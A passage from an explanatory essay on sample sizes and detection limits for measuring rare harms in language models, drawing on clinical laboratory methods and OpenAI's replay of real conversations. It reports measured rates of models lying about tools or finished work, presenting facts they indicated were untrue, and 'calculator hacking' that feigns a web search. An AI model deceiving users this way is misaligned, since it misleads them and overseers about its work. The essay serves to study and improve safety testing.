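Testers can avoid many of these artificial cues by using real conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) did this in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took conversations that users had held with an earlier ChatGPT model, removed identifying details, and cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message. A new model then wrote the next response, and a judge model labelled it. After the new model's release, they applied the same judge to its real responses. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations in total, from four releases.

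The replayed conversations looked much more like real use than traditional tests did. When the team asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled 98.9% to 100% of those from each group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.38% of those from real use. The rate for replayed conversations was within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real use. In the made-up example, replacing the test prompts with replayed conversations would cut the error from a factor of 95 to a factor of less than 1.2.

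Replaying conversations also reduces the information lost to clustering, because each response comes from a different conversation. The draws may still not be fully independent, since one person can hold many similar conversations.

The table compares some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 with the rates the team measured after release, all per 100,000 responses. The last column gives the rates for the previous model, GPT-5.2.

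| Behaviour | Forecast | GPT-5.4 in use | GPT-5.2 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presenting facts it had indicated were untrue | 127 | 322 | 268 |
| Disallowed sexual content | 92 | 110 | 89 |
| Harassment | 37 | 63 | 56 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 15.9 | 15.9 | 25 |
| Extremism | 1.3 | 4.6 | 0.9 |
| "Calculator hacking" | 1.7 | 35 | 11 |

Most forecasts over three releases were within a factor of two to five of the observed rate. The largest error among the 20 categories was for calculator hacking, which means using the web browser as a calculator while appearing to have searched for something. That forecast was 21 times too low.

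This is impressive for events with rates of a few per 100,000, but assuming that the previous model's rates would not change worked just as well overall. The replay forecasts for GPT-5.4 were better than that assumption in 11 of the 20 categories. They were more useful when behaviour did change, with the smaller error in 8 of the 11 categories where the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5.

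Williams and colleagues also compared their method with OpenAI's usual tests, which use real prompts that had previously caused failures. GPT-5.4 produced disallowed hateful content in response to 5.7% of these prompts, but in only 0.039% of its responses in use. This difference is expected, because OpenAI chose the prompts for their difficulty. But the tests were also poor at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Among categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, they predicted the right direction 54% of the time, compared with 92% for replayed conversations. In the extremism category, neither GPT-5.2 nor GPT-5.4 failed on any of the difficult prompts, but the rate in use rose about fivefold from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4. The GPT-5.2 rate must be based on only one or two responses, though.

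The arithmetic of sequencing depth applies to these samples too. The team looked for new types of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 that they weren't tracking. They assumed that their audit would detect any type that appeared at least ten times in about 700,000 conversations, and they allowed a 5% chance of missing any of up to ten such types. To stay within that limit, each type needs an expected count of about 20, or a rate of about 0.003%. The audit found no new type. Its ability to detect one is less certain, because the main evidence is that it would have detected calculator hacking in an earlier model, GPT-5.1, where the behaviour was fairly common.

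A good forecast also doesn't show that the labels are right. The same judge labelled the replayed and the real responses, so its false positives would raise both rates. It flagged only 3.7 responses per 100,000 for unsafe help with self-harm, so a false positive rate of 2 per 100,000 would make about half of those flags false.

### What samples of real traffic miss

Replaying keeps the user's message but can't always recreate everything around it. When the team traced the errors for GPT-5.4, the largest came from differences between their test system and the real service, such as how tools behaved. Without those differences, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. A replay also covers only the next response, so it can't show how a user would have reacted or whether a conversation would have become harmful five messages later.

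The old model wrote some of the earlier messages, which can affect how the conversation looks to the new one. Li and colleagues found that conversations written by Claude models seemed more like real use to every model they tested. The difference remained when they replaced the last nine messages with another model's text. They advise testers to use conversations from the same family of models, as OpenAI did.

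People's use of a model also changes. In a typical category, OpenAI's measured rates varied more from week to week under one model than between that model and the next, although updates to the service may explain part of this. A smaller sample from last week may therefore give a better forecast than a very large one from last month, even though the larger sample estimates last month's rate precisely.

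Outside testers rarely have access to private conversations. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) tried a public substitute, WildChat, a collection of conversations that users agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. They replayed about 100,000 of these with recent OpenAI models and compared the resulting failure rates with those in actual use. The predictions were wrong by a factor of about three on average, and 95% were within a factor of 11, which is accurate enough to tell a common failure from a rare one.

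The errors were about 37 times larger for the six categories most closely tied to agents, such as lying about tools or about finished work. About two thirds of the WildChat sample had no more than two user messages, so it contains little that resembles a long task with tools. OpenAI used a second model to imitate the tools' replies to its own coding agent. When the second model had a copy of the original code and other context, a model asked to pick the real session chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, almost exactly chance. Those sessions came from OpenAI's employees, whose work may differ from that of outside users.

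Even a company's own traffic sample leaves some traffic out. The ChatGPT study excluded users who had not allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve models. It also excluded temporary chats, business accounts, conversations with attached files, and traffic from outside software that calls the model directly. People with harmful intentions might well prefer temporary chats or direct access, in which case the rates over all traffic would be higher than the measured ones.

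Sampling would probably still miss very rare harms. A sample of 1 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of containing a failure that happens once in 10 million. OpenAI compares the two approaches and rates traditional tests as better for severe but rare risks. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions could oversample riskier conversations, as in importance sampling. Oversampling would not help with a harm that depends on a new ability, because no existing conversation uses that ability.

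## How detection limits are checked, and a worked test plan

The sample sizes in earlier sections depend on the test's error rates. Laboratories measure these rates by testing samples with known contents, and use the results to calculate the lowest level of a variant that the test can reliably find. Someone testing a language model could run similar checks on the judge and on the test as a whole.

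### Blank, detection and quantitation

The Clinical and Laboratory Standards Institute covers three limits in *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures*. The limit of blank is the highest signal a laboratory should expect from a sample without the variant. The limit of detection is the lowest level of the variant that reliably gives a signal above the limit of blank. The limit of quantitation, often higher still, is the lowest level the test can also measure with a stated accuracy.

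Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give the usual formulas:

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × standard deviation of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × standard deviation of low-level samples

In a bell curve, 5% of values lie more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean, and another 5% lie at least that far below it. About 5% of blanks therefore give a false signal, and the test misses about 5% of samples at the limit of detection.

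Many laboratories have measured only blanks and set the limit of detection two or more standard deviations above the blanks' mean. Armbruster and Pry quote the objection that this "defines only the ability to measure nothing", because nobody has checked that a sample with a little of the variant would exceed the limit. They recommend that a manufacturer test 60 blanks and 60 low-level samples, and that a laboratory checking the manufacturer's figures test 20 of each. Twenty is a weak check because, at 95% confidence, the true detection rate could be as low as 86% even if all 20 low-level samples give a signal. Showing that the rate is at least 95% with the same confidence takes 59 detections out of 59.

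The three limits can be far apart, as a recent blood test shows. *Development of a clinical-grade ultrasensitive droplet digital PCR test* (Jackson, Barnett and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for 11 mutations that make breast tumours resistant to some hormone treatments. The test splits a sample into thousands of droplets and counts those that contain one of the mutations.

| Limit | Variant copies per test, across the 11 mutations |
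|---|---|
| Limit of blank | 0 to 3.4 |
| Copies required for a positive result | 2 to 4 |
| Limit of detection (95% of samples test positive) | 6.8 to 22.9 |
| Limit of quantitation | 17 to 136 |

By the Poisson formula, a test that requires two copies should detect 95% of samples that contain an average of 4.7 copies. The measured limits for mutations with that requirement were higher, at 6.8 to 14.8 copies, perhaps because the laboratory loses some DNA while preparing the sample. The measurements are also imprecise, with a 95% interval of 0.1 to 13.5 copies for the lowest limit.

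A test can have a limit of detection without a limit of quantitation. In *Limit of Blank Variability as a Determinant of Analytical Sensitivity*, a test for a bacterium could detect 4.4 copies, but none of the low-level samples gave results consistent enough to set a limit of quantitation.

A detection limit can also stop being valid if the laboratory later chooses a stricter threshold for reporting a variant. *Integrated longitudinal analysis of ctDNA, radiologic response, and tumor volume* gives a 95% detection limit of 6.21 variant molecules for its sequencing test, which reports a variant only if it finds at least seven. If both figures refer to molecules counted in the same way, a sample with an average of 6.21 would reach seven only 43% of the time, and would need an average of 11.8 to reach it 95% of the time.

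### Why a limit of blank of zero proves little

The limit of blank allows 5% of blanks to give a false signal, so it can be zero even when a test gives some false signals. *Personalized and Tumor Informed Circulating Tumor DNA Assay* reports a limit of blank of 0% for a single variant, although its sequencing test made 5 false calls at 2,200 positions in healthy people's blood. By the same definition, a judge that wrongly flagged 0.2% of harmless responses would have a limit of blank of zero for a single response. If 0.1% of responses were harmful, that judge would raise about two false flags for every harmful response.

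Finding no false positives in a validation study only sets an upper limit on the false positive rate. *Pan-tumor validation of FoundationOne®CDx as a companion diagnostic for RET fusions* reports a rate of 0% because none of 331 tests on blanks detected a RET fusion. By the rule of three, the rate could be as high as 0.9%. The 331 tests came from only 33 samples, and if false positives tend to recur in the same sample, the limit could be as high as 8.7%.

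### From error rate and depth to a limit

When errors are random, a laboratory can calculate a detection threshold from the error rate and the depth alone. Dreyer, Utpatel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Detection of low-frequency resistance-mediating SNPs in next-generation sequencing data* for tuberculosis bacteria, where a drug-resistant minority can cause treatment to fail. They assumed an error rate of 0.326% per letter. At a depth of 400×, errors would produce an average of 1.3 reads with a wrong letter at each position. They would produce three or more such reads 14% of the time and four or more 4% of the time, so four is the smallest number that passes a 5% significance test. Because four reads are 1% of 400, they describe 400× as enough to detect a variant at 1%.

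However, this limit is less demanding than a 95% limit of detection. A variant at exactly 1% produces four reads on average, so it reaches the threshold only about 57% of the time. Detecting it 95% of the time, with the same error rate and significance test, would require a depth of about 1,570×.

The team also tested the software on six known mixtures, in which resistant DNA made up 1%, 5% or 10% of the sample. The software found the right mutation in all six mixtures, including both at 1%. Two detections out of two are compatible with a true detection rate as low as 22%. In one of the 1% mixtures, only 3 of 394 reads showed the mutation, too few to meet the four-read threshold. The software still detected it, presumably because the letters in that sample had high quality scores, implying an error rate of about one in 4,600.

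Butler, Boniface and colleagues (2019), in *Circulating tumor DNA dynamics using patient-customized assays are associated with outcome*, looked for tumour DNA in the blood of ten women with breast cancer, using a separate set of mutations for each woman. They measured each set's error rate, rather than assuming it, by sequencing blanks to an average depth of 200,000×, and used the upper end of its 95% interval to be cautious. They then calculated a separate detection limit for each blood sample because the depth varied. A tester could likewise calculate a limit for each model test instead of quoting one limit for a method.

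### Known mixtures of DNA

Mixing two DNA samples in known proportions tests the whole procedure at once, as the SMaHT benchmark did with melanoma and normal cells. Geneticists also share reference samples with known variants. One of the most widely used is HG002, one man's DNA, from the Genome in a Bottle project. *Characterization of subclonal variants in HG002 Genome in a Bottle reference material* lists 85 confirmed mosaic variants in HG002 and 2.45 billion positions where a caller should find no others. According to the paper's preprint, *A robust benchmark for detecting low-frequency variants*, those positions contain no other mosaic variants above 2% VAF, so they can serve as a blank down to that level.

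The blank matters as much as the known variants, because sensitivity doesn't measure false positives. On the same 300× data, one set-up found 82 of the 85 variants and made 80,965 additional calls, while another found 83 and made one additional call. This wasn't a fair comparison of the callers, because only the second set-up used the parents' DNA to rule out inherited variants, and the participants already knew the sample.

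A reference sample can change. The VAFs of the 85 variants differed between batches of DNA from the same cell line, probably because the cells kept evolving in culture, so laboratories need to use the official batch. A tester who uses a commercial model as a reference would have a similar problem whenever the developer updated it.

A reference sample may also contain many more variants than its list includes. Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Expanding the Genome in a Bottle Truth Set*, adapted NanoSeq, the very accurate form of duplex sequencing, to cover nearly the whole genome instead of the original 30% to 40%. In mixtures of Genome in a Bottle samples, they found about 120,000 to 160,000 mutations per sample that were missing from the existing lists. More than 98% of these also appeared in older sequencing data from the same samples. Scoring a very sensitive caller against the old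 lists would therefore have marked many correct calls as false. The agreement between the two methods is strong evidence that the mutations are real, but both methods use short reads, so reads placed wrongly in the genome could cause the same error in both.

### Known mixtures for language models

A tester can check a judge by giving it a mixture of responses that people have labelled harmful or harmless. This measures the judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, but only for the kinds of response in the mixture.

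Two studies of other automated checks show how much such tests can establish. *Point-in-Time Audit Before Alpha* (2026) planted 40 errors in financial trading data, and an automated audit correctly identified the type of all 40. By the exact formula, that shows only that the audit would catch at least 93% of such errors. The researchers also designed the errors around the audit's own rules, so the result doesn't show whether the audit would catch unknown kinds. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) ran an automated evaluator on 20 components with no planted faults, and it raised no false alarms. The paper reports an upper limit of 13.9% on the false alarm rate, below the 20% chosen in advance as acceptable. That limit is too high to be useful when checking for a harm that occurs once in 1,000 responses.

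The same paper found that the share of traffic affected by a planted fault predicted the evaluator's response better than the share of the component that the fault altered. For a model trained to misbehave, the measure that corresponds to affected traffic is how often its responses are harmful, not how much of its training data someone changed.

Such a model could test the whole procedure, including the prompts, settings and threshold, but its true harm rate might differ from the intended one. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (Singh, 2026) reports a similar difficulty with simulated robots controlled by language models. Singh switched a planted fault on at random, aiming for the robots to come too close together in a set share of runs. In one simulation, the target was 43%, but they came too close in 8 of 39 runs (21%), which was outside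 the range he had set beforehand. The fault worked every time it was on. The shortfall arose mainly because the robots came too close in only 1 of the 32 runs without the fault, whereas earlier runs had suggested about 7. In another simulation, the target was 49% and the result was 37%, which was within the range.

A tester should therefore measure the harm rate of a deliberately misbehaving model by plain sampling before relying on that model. At a rate of 0.1%, 100,000 responses would contain about 100 harmful ones, enough to estimate the rate with a typical error of 10% of its value.

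Mixing the outputs of two models would give a more predictable harm rate without new training. Software could send most requests to a well-behaved model and a random few to a deliberately unsafe one. If the unsafe model gave harmful answers half the time, sending it one request in 500 would produce a harm rate of 0.1%, plus whatever the well-behaved model added. This would reveal a judge that never flags anything, or a scoring form with no category for the harm. It wouldn't show whether the test includes the right prompts, because the planted harm would be equally likely on every prompt, while real failures cluster on a few. A model trained to fail on certain prompts would also test the choice of prompts, but only for the kind of clustering the tester had thought of.

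### A plan for a harm rate of one in 1,000

Suppose a tester wants to detect a harm rate of 0.1% using a judge with 90% sensitivity and a 0.1% false positive rate. The tester takes prompts from real conversations and draws one response to each, to avoid losing information to clustering.

If a model's harm rate is 0.1%, 6,300 responses have a 95% chance of including at least three harmful ones, by the several-hits rule. But the tester sees only which responses are flagged. A harmless model would get 6.3 false flags on average. A model with a harm rate of 0.1% would average 12.0 flags, because its measured rate would be 0.19%. To keep the chance of a false alarm below 5%, the tester has to set the threshold at 12 flags, since a harmless model would get 11 or more 5.6% of the time and 12 or more 2.8% of the time. The model with a harm rate of 0.1% would reach that threshold only 53% of the time.

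In laboratory terms, this test has a limit of blank of 11 flags and a limit of detection of 0.21%, twice the target. Its limit of quantitation is about 0.53% if defined as the rate at which the typical error falls to 20%, even if the tester knows the judge's error rates exactly.

One remedy is to draw about 19,000 responses. A harmless model would then average 19 flags and the harmful one 36, so a threshold of 27 flags would separate them well enough.

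The test needs far fewer responses if people read every flag. The chance that a response is both harmful and flagged is 0.1% × 90%, or 0.09%, so 3,328 responses give a 95% chance of at least one true flag. People would read about six flags on average, three true and three false.

| Plan | Judge's false positive rate | Responses | Chance of detecting a 0.1% harm rate | Chance of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
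| Count flags, require 12 | 0.1% | 6,300 | 53% | 2.8% |
| Count flags, require 27 | 0.1% | 19,000 | 95% | 4.9% |
| Count flags, require 3 | 0.01% | 6,300 | 95% | 2.6% |
| People read every flag | 0.1% | 3,328 | 95% | None, if the readers make no mistakes |

Readers make mistakes, and wrongly confirming a false flag matters more than missing a true one. If readers missed one true flag in 10, the tester would need about 3,700 responses instead of 3,328. If they wrongly confirmed one false flag in 20, a harmless model would have a 15% chance of failing the test. A second person should therefore read any response that would decide the result.

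To check the judge's sensitivity, the tester could plant 100 harmful responses. If the judge flagged 90 of them, the 95% interval for its sensitivity would run from 82% to 95%. At 82%, the plan would need about 3,650 responses, so this uncertainty adds little to the sample size.

Reading a random sample of the responses that the judge did not flag is much less efficient. *Finite-Sample Coverage Audits for High-Recall Candidate Generation* (2026) gives a formula for how many a person must read, without finding a miss, to limit the number of misses in the whole pool. In the 6,300-response plan, reading 1,885 unflagged responses and finding no misses would show that the judge had missed at most nine. The expected number of misses is only 0.6, so this check could reveal a badly broken judge but could not measure a sensitivity of 90%.

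### Checking the false positive rate

The third plan in the table needs a judge with a false positive rate of 0.01%. By the formula for tests with no hits, showing an upper limit of 0.01% requires the judge to label 29,956 known-harmless responses without a single false flag. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) applies the same formula to software that detects AI-written text, and adds that researchers must fix the number of texts in advance and that several texts by the same author may not count as independent. Responses to the same prompt may not be independent either, so the test responses should come from many different prompts.

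The judge in the other plans would fail this test, since it would wrongly flag about 30 of the 30,000. The tester could still use the result to set a threshold, but not very precisely, because 30 false flags are compatible with a false positive rate from 0.067% to 0.143%. At the upper end, a harmless model would average nine flags in 6,300 responses, and the 12-flag threshold would have a 20% chance of a false alarm instead of 2.8%. The plan in which people read every flag doesn't have this weakness, because a higher false positive rate only gives them more to read.

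Armbruster and Pry say that a blank should be "commutable with patient specimens", meaning that the test should react to it as it would to a real sample. Thirty thousand harmless answers about cooking would be a poor blank for a judge that typically errs by flagging refusals that explain a danger. Harmless answers from the model under test to the same kinds of prompts would be better blanks.

If harm is rare, nearly all of the 30,000 answers are harmless, so people can estimate the judge's false-positive rate by reading only the flagged answers, counting the false flags and dividing by 30,000. With the judge in this plan and a harm rate of 0.1%, they would need to read about 57 answers.

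Once the parts work separately, the tester could run the whole plan on the mixed outputs of a safe and an unsafe model. Twenty runs of 3,328 responses each would take about 67,000 responses. If the plan has a 95% chance of detection, 19 runs should find the planted harm on average, but two or more will miss it about a quarter of the time. Two failures would therefore be a reason to do more runs, not to abandon the plan.

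### What a report should state

Developers have sometimes reported zero or near-zero results without enough detail to calculate a detection limit. Singh looked for one zero or near-zero result from each of eight developers in documents published from January 2025 to August 2026. Three developers gave a count. Four gave no denominator (the number of cases tested) for the selected claim, including Microsoft, which reported a 0% "defect rate" for self-harm with Phi-4-Mini. He found no qualifying document from the eighth, Mistral, among the 50 news posts he searched.

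The three counts come from tests of what models can do, such as hacking, and the number of trials in each is small. The last column shows the upper limit that each would support if the tasks or runs were independent:

| Developer and model | Result | 95% upper limit on the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, o3-mini | 0 of 10 runs of one task | 25.9% |
| Anthropic, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0 of 4 tasks | 52.7% |
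| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0 of 13 challenges | 20.6% |

Even these limits are not comparable, because Anthropic counted a task as solved if any of 30 attempts succeeded, Google allowed 5 to 30 attempts depending on difficulty, and OpenAI counted single runs. If Anthropic's model made all 30 attempts at each task, it failed 120 times in total. The upper limit on its success rate per attempt would then be 2.5% if the attempts were independent, but repeated attempts at the same task probably weren't.

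Singh picked the earliest suitable document from each developer, so the audit can't show how common the practice is. A developer may also give the missing number elsewhere, but a reader of those four claims could not have worked out how much evidence supported them.

A report can also give several limits when it isn't clear which assumption is right. *Re-executing Coding-Agent Evaluations* (2026) re-ran tests of AI-written code to see whether any accepted solution would now fail, and none did. For one group of solutions, the paper gives an upper limit on the failure rate of 4.95% if the solutions are independent, which matches a sample of 59. The solutions came from 25 tasks, and if only the tasks are independent, the limit on the share of tasks affected is 11.29%. If 13 further solutions that the researchers could not evaluate all count as failures, the limit on the failure rate is 27.17%.

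*Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on moderating online content, recommends separating "no finding" from "uninformative". A test with too few cases to find a problem is uninformative, and the researchers should decide how many are too few before they extract the data. In the worked plan, a tester could state beforehand that fewer than 3,328 labelled responses would be uninformative about a harm rate of 0.1%.

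When a test finds failures, the report should give the counts as well as the rate. *PresenceBench* (2026), a study of how models adapt to a user's state of mind, reports 13 safety failures in 360 human-rated cases, or 3.61%, with an exact 95% interval from 1.94% to 6.10%. The raters agreed on 99.72% of cases. One set of instructions led to 6 failures in 72 cases and another to 1 in 72, a difference that could be due to chance, according to the paper.

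For the plan in which people read every flag, a report with a made-up clean result could look like this:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Responses | 3,328, a number fixed in advance |
| Prompts | 3,328 different ones, with their source, dates and method of selection |
| Settings | Model version, temperature, system instructions, tools and length limit |
| Definition of harm | The written policy, with disputed cases counted separately |
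| Judge | Model and instructions; flagged 90 of 100 planted harmful responses |
| Flags | 3, all read by two people, none confirmed |
| Missing data | No responses cut off or left unlabelled |
| Upper limit | Harm rate below 0.11% with a judge sensitivity of 82%, the low end of its interval |

The report should define harm because the rate depends on the definition. Kaur points out that harmful outputs are more common under a stricter judge that also flags borderline responses, so a test that is too small for one definition may be large enough for another.

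Missing data can matter more than any other entry. If the judge had failed to label 10 of the 3,328 responses, and all 10 were harmful, the upper limit would rise from 0.11% to at least 0.5%.
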